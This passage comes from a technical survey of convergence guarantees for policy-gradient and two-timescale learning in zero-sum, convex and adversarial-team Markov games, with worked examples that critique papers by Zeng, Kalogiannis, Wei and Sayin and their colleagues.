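Zeng and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, at every step $k$ in the original game, Row's guaranteed payoff falls short of the game's value by an amount of order $k^{-1/3}$, and Column could gain an amount of the same order by switching to a best response. Reducing both amounts tenfold therefore takes a thousand times as many steps.

Most of the remaining error comes from the bonus. When each player has two actions, it adds at most $2\tau_k\log 2/(1-\gamma)$ to Row's shortfall. The published bound omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is needed because the bonus accrues at every step of play. The published conditions on $\alpha_0$, $\beta_0$ and $\tau_0$ also contradict one another. They use $\tau_0$ to bound how fast the gradients change, although the bonus's weight at the first step is only $\tau_0/h^{1/3}$. If the conditions use $\tau_0/h^{1/3}$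 instead, a large enough $h$ satisfies all of them, and the rate is unaffected.

More importantly, the two quantities do not establish an equilibrium in the original game, because both can be zero while Column's policy is easy to exploit, as the fast player's policy was in plain matching pennies. This cannot happen in the regularised game, where best responses are unique, but the proof only keeps the combined error below a multiple of $\tau_k$. That bound keeps Column's policy within a fixed distance of the regularised equilibrium, but the distance need not shrink. The last-iterate guarantee therefore covers only the slow player, much like the average-iterate one.

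The staged algorithm can be corrected by continuing its final stage at a fixed weight. The combined error then keeps falling geometrically, and both policies approach the regularised equilibrium. This raises the total only to order $\epsilon^{-3}\log(1/\epsilon)$.

Zeng and colleagues compare their rate with a rate of at best $k^{-1/10.5}$ for Daskalakis and colleagues. Part of the difference between the rates arises because Daskalakis and colleagues estimate gradients from play.

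### Games that the assumption excludes

Every regularised equilibrium gives each action a positive probability, but Zeng and colleagues need one lower bound $c$ on these probabilities that holds for all entropy weights. Because the weight goes to zero, this bound requires the original game to have a completely mixed equilibrium, in which both players use every action in every state.

This is a severe restriction. It excludes any game with a clearly bad action, and therefore most games people play. Consider a game with the reward matrix

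$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

in every state. Row's second action is always better by 2, so the regularised equilibrium gives the first action a probability of $1/(1+e^{2/\tau})$. That is 0.12 at $\tau=1$ and $2\times10^{-9}$ at $\tau=0.1$. The gradient condition contains the square of this number, so the proven speed collapses long before the bias is small.

The assumption is also hard to check, because the equilibrium depends on future values as well as on immediate rewards. Zeng and colleagues build their main test game from the reward matrices

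$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\3&10\end{pmatrix},$$

one for each of two states. They state that when the larger entries lie on one diagonal in this way, any transition probabilities give a completely mixed game. Their own transition probabilities provide a counterexample. Subtracting 0.7 from all four rewards in the second state preserves the pattern, but Row's second action in the first state then becomes better whatever Column does, and the equilibrium there is pure.

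### The experiments

The unmodified test game is completely mixed, has a discount factor of 0.9 and starts in either state with equal probability. Zeng and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations with exact gradients, a slow step of 0.001, a fast step of 0.01 and an entropy weight of $(k+1)^{-1/3}$, which falls from 1 to 0.027. The last iterate oscillated at first and converged smoothly after about 10,000 iterations. Without the bonus, the last iterate did not converge, and the average of the policies converged more slowly than the regularised last iterate.

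These runs show that the bonus damps the cycling, but they are far from the conditions of the theorem. The slow step stayed constant, and the learning-rate ratio was 10. The smallest equilibrium probability in this game is 0.15, so $c$ is at most 0.15. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the theorem then requires a ratio of about $6\times10^{14}$ at $\tau=1$. The staged algorithm would cut the bonus's weight by about 0.001% per stage and need some 64,000 stages to halve it. The runs also used the theorem's two error measures, which can miss a poor policy for Column.

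A second experiment tested the mixing assumption by keeping the transition probabilities and using the matrix with entries 1 to 4 in both states, where the equilibrium is pure. The regularised method still converged, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the assumption may be an artefact of their proof. This is a mild test, because neither player's preferred action changes and plain GDA also converged. Matching pennies with a third, losing action would be a harder test, since the players would have to abandon that action while the other two still produce cycles.

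### Dropping the assumption and sampling the gradients

The trouble comes from the factor $p(1-p)$ in the softmax gradient. Multiplicative-weights methods remove it by updating the log-odds directly, which in matching pennies gives $u\leftarrow u+\eta(2x-\tau u)$. With an entropy bonus, these methods converge geometrically in matrix games, even when the original game has several equilibria, according to *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022). Cen and Chi describe an extension to Markov games whose error is multiplied by $1-\eta\tau$ at each step. The extension needs separate estimates of the action values, so it is no longer plain policy gradient. *Near-Optimal Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov games* (2023) cites a last-iterate rate of about $1/T$ after $T$ steps for this wider family of methods.

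Another option is to put a lower bound on the probabilities. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) does this for one-shot games in which each player faces several neighbours. The bound decreases over time, the entropy weight decays as $t^{-1/6}$, and the last iterate is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium after about $\epsilon^{-6}$ steps.

It is still unclear whether $k^{-1/3}$ is the best possible rate for plain gradient descent-ascent, a question Doan (2024) raises in *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*. Doan's method averages noisy gradient samples before using them, which reduces the mean squared error of a two-timescale scheme to order $1/k$. The proof requires strong monotonicity, a condition similar to strong convexity, and the payoff of a Markov game does not satisfy it. In *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*,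 Zeng and Doan (2024) extend the method to samples from a single continuing run of play. They list zero-sum Markov games among its applications and adapt the analysis to the games' structure.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee for sampled play. Each player sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs along one trajectory. Zhang replaces the entropy with a log barrier, $-\sum_a\log p_a$, whose curvature near zero grows as $1/p_a^2$ rather than $1/p_a$. This steadies the updates for rare actions, where sampled gradients are noisiest. A small floor on the probabilities, which shrinks together with the regularisation weight, keeps every action in use.

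With high probability, the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy is of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, at every round $t$ and from every starting state. Reaching an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps of play. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) gave the previous result in the same setting, a rate slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. Both players follow the same rule, so neither has to learn more slowly than the other.

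Zhang does not assume a completely mixed equilibrium, but does assume that play reaches every state within a bounded expected time, whatever stationary policies the players use. The original two-state game meets this condition because play alternates between A and B. The changed version does not, since Row can stay at A forever.

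## Convex objectives and team games against one adversary

Zeng and colleagues could reach equilibrium only in games where both players use every action, because their gradient condition weakens as action probabilities shrink. A different regulariser, which acts on how often play visits each state and action, removes that restriction. Working with these visit frequencies also makes it possible to handle goals that no reward can express, and games in which a team faces one opponent.

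### Occupancy measures and hidden convexity

The occupancy measure of a player's policy is the share of discounted time that play spends on each pair of a state and one of that player's actions:

$$\lambda(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Summing $\lambda(s,a)$ over actions gives $d(s)$, the visitation share from the introductory section, and the policy is $\pi(a\mid s)=\lambda(s,a)/d(s)$.

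Take the changed two-state game again, in which Row chooses whether to leave A and its two actions at B earn 2 and 0 on average. The payoff was neither convex nor concave in Row's probabilities. In terms of the occupancy measure it is

$$V(A) = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\lambda(B,\text{good}) = 20\,\lambda(B,\text{good}),$$

which is linear. The set of possible occupancy measures is also simple. The entries are non-negative and add up to 1, and because play reaches B only by moving there one step earlier, the two entries at B add up to $0.9\,\lambda(A,\text{move})$. These are linear constraints, so the set is convex.

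The earlier counterexample to concavity disappears when policies are represented by their occupancy measures. The policy that never moves and acts badly at B earns 0, and the one that always moves and acts well earns 9.47. Averaging their action probabilities gave a policy that earned Row 3.10. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that moves with probability 0.345 and always acts well at B. It earns 4.74, exactly the average of the two payoffs.

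Optimisation researchers call a function hidden convex if it becomes convex after an invertible change of variables. The inverse must also be well behaved, so that a small change in the new variables means a small change in the old ones. That fails if play always starts at A, because a Row that never leaves A has the same occupancy measure whatever it would do at B. If play can start in every state, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability, two occupancy measures at distance $\Delta$ come from policies at most $K\Delta$ apart, where

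$$K=\frac{2}{\rho_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

When both states are equally likely starts and $\gamma=0.9$, $K$ is 40.

Gradient domination follows from concavity. Suppose a player's payoff is concave in its occupancy measure and falls short of the best response by $g$. Moving the occupancy measure a fraction $t$ of the way along a straight line to that of the best response raises the payoff by at least $tg$. The two occupancy measures are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so the policy moves by at most $\sqrt2\,Kt$. The payoff therefore increases in some direction at a rate of at least $g/(\sqrt2K)$. Unlike the argument by Daskalakis and colleagues, this one does not use the fact that the payoff is a sum of rewards.

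With two players, however, each player's set of possible occupancy measures depends on the other's policy, so it changes whenever the other learns. Algorithms therefore update the policies, which each player can choose freely whatever the other does, and occupancy measures appear mainly in the proofs.

### Goals that rewards cannot express

*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt et al., 2025) defines a wider class of games in which each player's utility can be any continuous function that is concave in that player's occupancy measure. Ordinary Markov games are the special case where the utilities are linear.

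Suppose Row wants to spread its time as evenly as possible over the four state-action pairs of the two-state game, and so maximises the entropy of its occupancy measure. Starting from A, the best policy moves on with probability 0.59 and mixes evenly at B. Any ordinary reward that makes this policy optimal makes every other policy optimal too. This is because the policy uses every pair, so its occupancy measure lies in the interior of the feasible set, where a linear function can have a maximum only if it is constant. Zeng and colleagues also use an entropy bonus, but theirs rewards random choices within each state, regardless of how much time play spends there.

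Gemp and colleagues prove that such games still have equilibria in which every player uses a single stationary policy. The standard proof for Markov games fails here because it relies on value functions and on convex sets of best responses. In these games, the best responses form a convex set of occupancy measures but not a convex set of policies. The set of policies can still be shrunk continuously to a point, which is enough for a more general fixed-point theorem.

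To compute an equilibrium, they minimise a single loss, with no opposing player. Add $\tau$ times the entropy of its occupancy measure to each player's utility, take the gradient with respect to that measure, and project it onto the directions that keep the measure feasible. Call the result $G_i$. Concavity bounds what a player could gain in the regularised game by the length of $G_i$ times the largest possible distance, $\sqrt2$, and the entropy can change the gain by at most $\tau$ times its own maximum. So with $|S|$ states and $|A_i|$ actions,

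$$\text{gain of player } i \;\le\; \tau\log(|S||A_i|)+\sqrt2\,\|G_i\|.$$

The method, projected-gradient loss minimisation, runs gradient descent on $\sum_i\|G_i\|^2$ over all players' policies while gradually lowering $\tau$. If the loss reaches zero, the remaining exploitability comes only from $\tau$, but the loss is not guaranteed to reach zero because it is not convex in the policies. Similar annealing methods for ordinary games start from the equilibrium at very high $\tau$, where every player acts uniformly at random. In a convex Markov game, even this starting point is hard to find because the joint set of occupancy measures is not convex. Still, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the method found policies that were close to observed human play but earned both players more and were about a thousand times less exploitable.

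### Why Bellman equations fail

Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, gave the first convergence guarantees for the two-player zero-sum case of these games. The payoff $U(x,y)$ is convex in Column's occupancy measure and concave in Row's. Column is again the slow minimiser and Row the fast maximiser.

Most algorithms for Markov games use the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value as the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation requires that an action's reward in a state not depend on how often play reaches that state. The entropy objective violates this, because an extra visit to a state-action pair is worth $-\log\lambda(s,a)$, up to a constant. If Row mixes evenly at B, an extra visit to either pair there is worth 3.19 when Row moves from A to B a tenth of the time, and 1.44 when Row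 always does. The value of acting at B therefore depends on what Row does at A, so a state has no value of its own, and neither dynamic programming nor Q-learning applies.

Policy gradients still work because of the chain rule. At the current policies, the player computes the derivative of its utility with respect to each entry $\lambda(s,a)$ and uses these derivatives as the rewards in REINFORCE. It can estimate its occupancy measure by counting visits.

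### A regulariser for the fast player

Gradients alone are not enough, because matching pennies is itself a convex Markov game with one state, and plain gradient steps cycle there. Kalogiannis and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the fast player's payoff:

$$U^\nu(x,y)=U(x,y)-\frac{\nu}{2}\,\|\lambda_2(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_2$ is Row's occupancy measure. In matching pennies, $\lambda_2$ is simply Row's pair of probabilities and the payoff becomes $xy-\frac{\nu}{4}y^2$, up to a constant. Row's best response is now $2x/\nu$, cut off at $\pm1$, so it no longer jumps. The payoff that Column concedes to a best-responding Row changes from $|x|$ to

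$$\Phi^\nu(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/\nu & |x|\le\nu/2\\ |x|-\nu/4 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $\nu=1$ this is the Moreau envelope of $|x|$ that Lin and colleagues use in their proof only to analyse the iterates. Here Column descends the rounded function itself and needs no regulariser of its own.

In a game with several states, the penalty makes Row's payoff strongly concave in its occupancy measure, but not in its policy. In the policy it satisfies the proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Let $\ell$ bound how fast the gradient changes, and define the best improvement that a projected gradient step promises as

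$$I(y)=\max_{y'}\Big\{\langle\nabla_yU^\nu,\,y'-y\rangle-\frac{\ell}{2}\|y'-y\|^2\Big\}.$$

The condition is $\ell\, I(y)\ge\mu\,g$ for some fixed $\mu>0$, where $g$ is Row's shortfall from its best response. Without constraints, $\ell\,I(y)$ is half the squared gradient norm, and the condition reduces to the ordinary PŁ inequality. When there are constraints, a gradient that points out of the set of valid probabilities does not count as room for improvement.

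The straight-line argument shows where the condition comes from. If Row's occupancy measure is a distance $\Delta$ from that of its best response, moving a fraction $t$ of the way now gains at least $tg+\frac{\nu}{2}t(1-t)\Delta^2$. The policy moves by at most $Kt\Delta$, which costs at most $\ell K^2t^2\Delta^2$ in curvature and step penalty. At $t=\nu/(\nu+2\ell K^2)$ the terms in $\Delta^2$ cancel, which leaves

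$$\ell\,I(y)\;\ge\;\frac{\ell\nu}{\nu+2\ell K^2}\;g .$$

For small $\nu$ the constant is about $\nu/(2K^2)$. It depends on the starting distribution and the discount factor but not on any action probability, so it is unaffected when an equilibrium gives some actions zero probability. Kalogiannis and colleagues reach the same condition less directly and get a constant of order $\nu^2$.

They deduce from this that Row's best response changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in Column's policy. The tracking argument for strongly concave payoffs then applies.

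### Nested and alternating updates

Row can estimate the gradient of its penalty from its own visits. Column's policy also affects this penalty by changing where Row spends its time, but Column cannot estimate the corresponding gradient because it does not observe Row's actions. Column therefore follows the gradient of the original payoff, which differs from the regularised gradient by an amount proportional to $\nu$. Choosing $\nu$ of order $\epsilon$ keeps both this error and the shift in the equilibrium within the target accuracy.

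Kalogiannis and colleagues analyse both nested and alternating updates, with Column moving first in the alternating version. The published pseudocode for the alternating version attaches the penalty to Column's gradient, but the text and the nested version attach it to Row's. The table gives the number of episodes as the number of steps multiplied by the number of episodes per step, keeping only the dependence on $\epsilon$ and dropping logarithmic factors.

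| | Nested | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Column's step size | $\epsilon^{1.5}$ | $\epsilon^{3}$ |
| Row's step size | constant | constant |
| Column's steps | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| Row's steps per step of Column | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 1 |
| Total steps | $\epsilon^{-5.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| Episodes per step of Row | $\epsilon^{-8}$ | $\epsilon^{-5}$ |
| Total episodes | $\epsilon^{-13.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-11}$ |

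The nested version needs slightly fewer gradient steps, but the alternating version needs far fewer episodes. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the episodes by about 2,000 under alternating updates and by about 11,600 under nested ones. The factor is about 5,800 in the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues for ordinary Markov games, where the exponent of $1/\epsilon$ is 12.5.

The result is also stronger in that both players' policies form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, so a second run with the speeds exchanged is unnecessary. The penalty makes this possible by stopping the fast player from switching between equally good but exploitable responses. However, the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the best iterate.

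As before, the constants are enormous. The alternating bound contains $(1-\gamma)^{-49}$ and the 19th power of the total number of actions. For the two-state game with both starting states equally likely, $\epsilon=0.1$ and all other constants set to one, the bound is about $10^{71}$ steps. Part of the dependence on $\epsilon$ seems avoidable. In the general theorem behind the alternating method, the number of steps is proportional to $1/(\mu^2\epsilon^2)$, so if $\mu$ were of order $\nu$ instead of $\nu^2$, the dependence would fall from $\epsilon^{-6}$ to $\epsilon^{-4}$.

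If each player's utility is strongly concave in their own occupancy measure, for example because it includes a squared penalty for deviating from a target, no extra regulariser is needed. The number of steps then grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, the ratio of the step sizes does not depend on $\epsilon$, and for the alternating method the guarantee holds in expectation for the last iterate. The batch size still grows as $\epsilon^{-2}$.

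Kalogiannis and colleagues tested both methods on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses to the others. The state is the previous round's actions. The mixing assumption of Zeng and colleagues rules out this kind of game, because no equilibrium of a single round uses the fourth action. Over 100 random starts, exploitability fell to a small positive level set by $\nu$. A larger $\nu$ gave faster convergence but higher final exploitability, and more inner steps made the decline steadier. Both players used a step size of 0.1, so the experiment supports the regulariser but does not test the separation of learning rates.

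### Teams that cannot coordinate

In an adversarial team Markov game, several players share one reward and face a single adversary, who receives what the team loses. The team members choose their actions independently in each state, with no shared random signal. The game is a two-player zero-sum game if the team has one member, and purely cooperative if the adversary has only one action.

Treating the team as one large player greatly enlarges the action space, since ten members with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions but only 20 individual ones. It also lets the members correlate their choices, which the real team can't do. The difference matters in a one-shot game where two team members and an adversary each pick heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. If the team commits first, its best strategy is for each member to toss a separate fair coin, which wins a quarter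 of the time. If the adversary commits first, its best strategy is to toss a fair coin, and the team wins half the time by always picking heads. Because the order of commitment matters, the minimax theorem that Shapley extended to two-player Markov games does not carry over to teams.

Gradient domination also fails for the team as a whole. If the adversary's coin is fixed at heads and both team members pick tails, neither gains by switching alone, but they could win every time by switching together. Gradient domination still holds for each member separately, so the realistic target is a Nash equilibrium, in which no single member can improve. Finding the best policies for the team is intractable even in one-shot games with three players.

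### IPGmax and its linear program

The first polynomial-time algorithm for equilibria in these games is IPGmax, which Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) presented in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*. It repeats two moves:

1. The adversary computes an exact best response $y$ to the team's current policies.
2. Every team member takes one projected gradient step against $y$, independently of the others.

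This is the extreme case of the two-timescale design, in which the adversary fully best-responds to each team update. The team is in effect descending $\Phi(x)=\max_yV(x,y)$, which may be nonsmooth, and the analysis uses the Moreau envelope, as Lin and colleagues do. With step size of order $\epsilon^2$, some iterate $\hat x$ among roughly the first $\epsilon^{-4}$ is nearly stationary, meaning that it lies within $\epsilon$ of the minimiser $\tilde x$ of $\Phi(x)+\ell\|x-\hat x\|^2$.

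The algorithm has now found the team's policies, but the adversary's last best response may not form an equilibrium with them. The adversary needs a best response against which no team member can gain by switching policy alone. In the coin game, if both team members play fair coins, the team wins a quarter of the time whatever the adversary does, so every adversary policy is a best response. But if the algorithm returns heads for the adversary, either member can double the team's chance of winning by switching to heads. Only a fair coin for the adversary makes both members indifferent.

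To find it, Kalogiannis and colleagues write the problem of computing $\tilde x$ as a program over team policies $x$ and one number $v(s)$ per state:

$$\min_{x,\,v}\;\sum_s\rho(s)v(s)+\ell\|x-\hat x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(s,x,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,x,b)\,v(s')\le v(s)$$

for every state $s$ and adversary action $b$. For fixed $x$, the smallest $v$ that meets the constraints is the value of the adversary's best response. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, the price of tightening it slightly. These prices behave like an occupancy measure of the adversary. A positive price at $(s,b)$ means that the adversary uses $b$ in $s$, which happens only if $b$ is a best action there, and dividing each state's prices by their sum gives a policy. The conditions for an optimum in $x$ then state that no team member has an uphill direction against this policy. By gradient domination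 for each member, none can gain much. In the coin game, they require the adversary's prices for heads and tails to be equal.

The constraints contain products of the members' probabilities, so they are not convex and Lagrange multipliers need not exist in general. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that they do exist here. The algorithm has only $\hat x$, not $\tilde x$, so it searches for the multipliers with a linear program written in terms of $\hat x$, whose constraints are loose enough to allow for the gap of $\epsilon$ between the two points. The program always has a solution, and any solution yields an equilibrium policy with an error of order $\epsilon$.

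The running time is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and in the sum, rather than the product, of the players' action counts. A method whose running time depended on $\epsilon$ only through $\log(1/\epsilon)$ would be surprising, because team games include cooperative games, and finding mixed equilibria in those is complete for CLS, a class of problems that few researchers expect to be solvable in polynomial time.

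### Learning the equilibrium from play

IPGmax computes an equilibrium of a known game. Its linear program requires the rewards and transition probabilities that the adversary faces, which players who only observe their own rewards do not have. Its successor in *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes the linear program by subtracting $\frac{\nu}{2}\|\lambda\|^2$ from the adversary's payoff, where $\lambda$ is the adversary's occupancy measure. Kalogiannis and co-workers later reused this penalty for two-player convex games.

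With the penalty, the adversary has exactly one best response. When both team players flip fair coins, that response is also to flip a fair coin, which is the policy IPGmax needed a linear program to find. Because the best response is unique, the regularised $\Phi^\nu$ is differentiable everywhere, and its gradient equals the team's gradient against that response. So where this gradient is small, the team's policy and the adversary's best response form an approximate equilibrium.

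In the algorithm, ISPNG, the adversary first runs an inner loop of sampled gradient ascent. It estimates its occupancy measure $\hat\lambda$ from a batch of episodes and uses $r-\nu\hat\lambda$ as its reward, so actions lose value as the adversary uses them more. The team members then each take one REINFORCE step. No player observes another player's actions, and the two sides coordinate only by taking turns.

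The team's policies determine what the adversary can visit, so the proof must account for a set of occupancy measures that changes with those policies. Kalogiannis and colleagues show that the best occupancy measure moves by at most a multiple of the square root of the team's movement. For small movements this is much weaker than a proportional bound, so the team must take small steps.

| Quantity in ISPNG | Order |
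|---|---|
| Penalty weight $\nu$ | $\epsilon$ |
| Team's step size | $\epsilon^3$ |
| Team's steps | $\epsilon^{-5}$ |
| Adversary's step size | $\epsilon^4$ |
| Adversary's steps per team step | $\epsilon^{-5}$ |
| Episodes per adversary step | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |

The adversary's inner loops take about $\epsilon^{-16}$ episodes in total, so halving $\epsilon$ requires about 65,000 times as many episodes. The algorithm outputs an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium in expectation, and the bound is polynomial in every parameter of the game. The guarantee is again for the best iterate.

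The adversary's step is smaller than the team's here, which looks like the reverse of a two-timescale rule, but the inner loop compensates by giving the adversary enough steps to settle before the team moves. Both papers on team games leave open whether a single loop with two learning rates would work. The 2025 analysis by Kalogiannis and colleagues appears to supply the missing piece. It works with policies, whose sets do not shift, and obtains a proportional bound on the best response. Its general theorem for alternating updates assumes the proximal PŁ condition only for the fast player, and the regularised team payoff satisfies that condition. However, the paper applies the theorem only to two-player games, so a team version still needs a proof and a rate.

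## Separating policy learning from value learning

In the designs so far, one player learns slowly and the other quickly, so the opponents must agree in advance who will be slow. Another family of methods gives both players the same update rule and the same step sizes. Each player then updates its policy and its stored estimate of each state's value at different speeds.

### Each state as a matrix game

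Suppose both players hold a fixed estimate $v(s)$ of the value of every state to Row. Choosing actions in state $s$ is then a matrix game with payoffs

$$Q^s(a,b) = r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s'),$$

where $a$ is Row's action and $b$ is Column's. The expected payoff is bilinear in the two players' probabilities at $s$, so the non-convexity of the whole game disappears.

Shapley's minimax value iteration builds on this to compute the value of a game. It starts from any $v$. In each round, it solves the matrix game in every state and replaces each $v(s)$ with the value of that state's game. The value of a matrix game changes by at most the largest change in its entries, and $v$ is multiplied by $\gamma$ in those entries, so each round multiplies the largest error in $v$ by at most $\gamma$.

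In the changed two-state game, Row's first action at A keeps play at A. If the values start at zero, the first three rounds give $(v(A),v(B)) = (0,1)$, $(0.45,1)$ and $(0.65,1.41)$, and the values converge to $(3.10,3.79)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the largest error is below 0.02 after fifty rounds. At the limit, Row mixes evenly in both states, and Column plays its first action with probability 0.66 at A and 0.67 at B.

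Learners who do not know the game cannot solve these matrix games exactly, but they can approach a solution by playing them repeatedly, provided the matrices stay nearly fixed. If $v$ always equalled the value of the current policies, every policy change at B would alter the payoffs at A, and the players might never settle in either state. If $v$ changes slowly instead, each state is a nearly fixed matrix game, and the updates of $v$ approximate Shapley's iteration.

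### Optimistic steps with a slow critic

Plain gradient steps can fail to converge even when the matrix is fixed. In unbounded matching pennies, for example, they spiral outwards. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, therefore use optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA). Each player keeps a base point and plays a second point slightly ahead of it, using the latest gradient as an estimate of the next one. In unbounded matching pennies with both step sizes at 0.1, OGDA halves the distance from the equilibrium about every 137 steps, almost the same speed as extragradient.

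Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the action probabilities that Column and Row play in a given state, and let hats mark the base points. In every state, the method of Wei and colleagues computes

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat x_{t+1}&=\mathcal P\big(\hat x_t-\eta\,Q_t^{\top}y_t\big), & x_{t+1}&=\mathcal P\big(\hat x_{t+1}-\eta\,Q_t^{\top}y_t\big),\\
\hat y_{t+1}&=\mathcal P\big(\hat y_t+\eta\,Q_tx_t\big), & y_{t+1}&=\mathcal P\big(\hat y_{t+1}+\eta\,Q_tx_t\big),\\
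v_t&=(1-\alpha_t)\,v_{t-1}+\alpha_t\,y_t^{\top}Q_tx_t, & \alpha_t&=\frac{H+1}{H+t},\quad H=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}.
\end{aligned}$$

The matrix $Q_t$ uses the value estimates $v_{t-1}$, which start at zero. The critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates values, is slow only in the long run, because its step size $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero while the policy step $\eta$ stays constant. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha_t$ starts at 1 and reaches 0.1 at step 190.

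Here are two steps on the changed game, with exact payoffs and $\eta=0.05$. In both states, Row initially plays its first action with probability 0.8, and Column plays its first action with probability 0.25.

In step 1, the matrix at A is matching pennies, because all value estimates are zero. Column's average loss is 0.6 with its first action and $-0.6$ with its second. With two actions, a projected step moves the probability by $\eta/2$ times the difference between their payoffs, which is 0.03 for Column. Column's base point falls from 0.25 to 0.22, and it then plays 0.19. Row earns $-0.5$ with its first action and $0.5$ with its second, so it moves from 0.8 to a base point of 0.775 and plays 0.75. The critic records the average payoffs, $-0.3$ at A and $1.75$ at B.

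In step 2, the matrix at A becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1-0.27&-1-0.27\\-1+1.575&1+1.575\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.73&-1.27\\0.575&2.575\end{pmatrix}.$$

Row's second action now earns 3.085 more than its first, and 1.845 of this comes from the critic's higher estimate for B. Row's probability of staying at A therefore drops much faster than in step 1.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Equilibrium |
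|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's first action at A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Row's first action at B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Column's first action at A | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Column's first action at B | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Estimate $v(A)$ | 0 | −0.30 | −0.13 | 3.10 |
| Estimate $v(B)$ | 0 | 1.75 | 1.57 | 3.79 |

Two of the four probabilities are moving away from equilibrium, as they do under plain GDA. Optimism allows such temporary movements but keeps them from becoming permanent cycles.

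The proof follows the distance $d_t$ from a state's base points to the nearest equilibrium. Write $z_t=(x_t,y_t)$. In a fixed matrix game with a small enough step size,

$$d_{t+1}^2\le d_t^2+\eta^2\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|^2-\big(\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_t\|^2+\|z_t-\hat z_t\|^2\big).$$

The positive term is the price of a wrong guess at the next gradient, and over a run the negative terms outweigh it. In a Markov game the matrix also changes, which adds terms proportional to $\|Q_t-Q_{t+1}\|^2$ and to the matrix's error $\|Q_t-Q_*\|$, where $Q_*$ is the matrix at equilibrium. The slow critic keeps the first of these small. For the second, let $\Gamma_t$ be the largest error in any state's matrix. Wei and colleagues show that

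$$\Gamma_{t+1}\le\gamma\,\big(\text{weighted average of }\Gamma_1,\dots,\Gamma_t+\text{regret}_t\big),$$

where the regret measures how far the players have fallen short of equilibrium play in the states' matrix games. With no regret, this is Shapley's contraction applied to an average of past errors.

With exact payoffs, the exploitability of the base points, averaged over $T$ steps, is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ even from the worst starting state. The last iterate also converges, with squared distance from the equilibrium set of order $1/T$. Both results cover both players at once and do not require the equilibrium to use every action, unlike the theorem of Zeng and colleagues. The constants are poor, however. For two states and $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem requires a step size of at most about $2\times10^{-7}$, which makes the bound on the squared distance more than $10^{31}/T$. This bound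 also contains $1/C^4$, where $C$ measures how quickly a player's possible gain rises as the policies move away from equilibrium. Such a $C$ exists for every game but can be tiny.

When the players have to estimate payoffs from play, they hold their policies fixed for a batch of steps before each update. Reaching an average exploitability of $\xi$ then takes about $\xi^{-8}$ steps of play in total. Both players must start and end their batches together, so they still need some coordination.

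### Learning from one's own payoffs

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, do without batches. Each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and may not even know that it has an opponent. It stores an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions and an estimate $v(s)$ for each state, and repeats these steps:

1. On arriving in a new state $s'$, it updates the estimate for the state and action it has just left, $\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\hat Q(s,a)+\frac{\alpha}{\pi(a\mid s)}\big(r+\gamma v(s')-\hat Q(s,a)\big)$.
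2. It draws its next action from the softmax policy, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\hat Q(s',a)/\tau)$.
3. It moves $v(s')$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average of $\hat Q(s',a)$ under this policy.

The estimates $\hat Q$ average over the opponent's actions, so they reflect the opponent's behaviour without the player observing it. Dividing the step size by $\pi(a\mid s)$, with the result capped at 1, compensates for uneven sampling. An action with probability 0.1 is updated a tenth of the time, but with steps ten times as large, so all the estimates have the same average learning rate.

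The policy has no step size of its own because it follows directly from $\hat Q$, so $\hat Q$ and the policy change quickly while $v$ changes slowly. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues use $\alpha=c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta=1/c$ after $c$ visits to a state. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ grows without limit, as the theory requires, but is only about 4 after a million visits.

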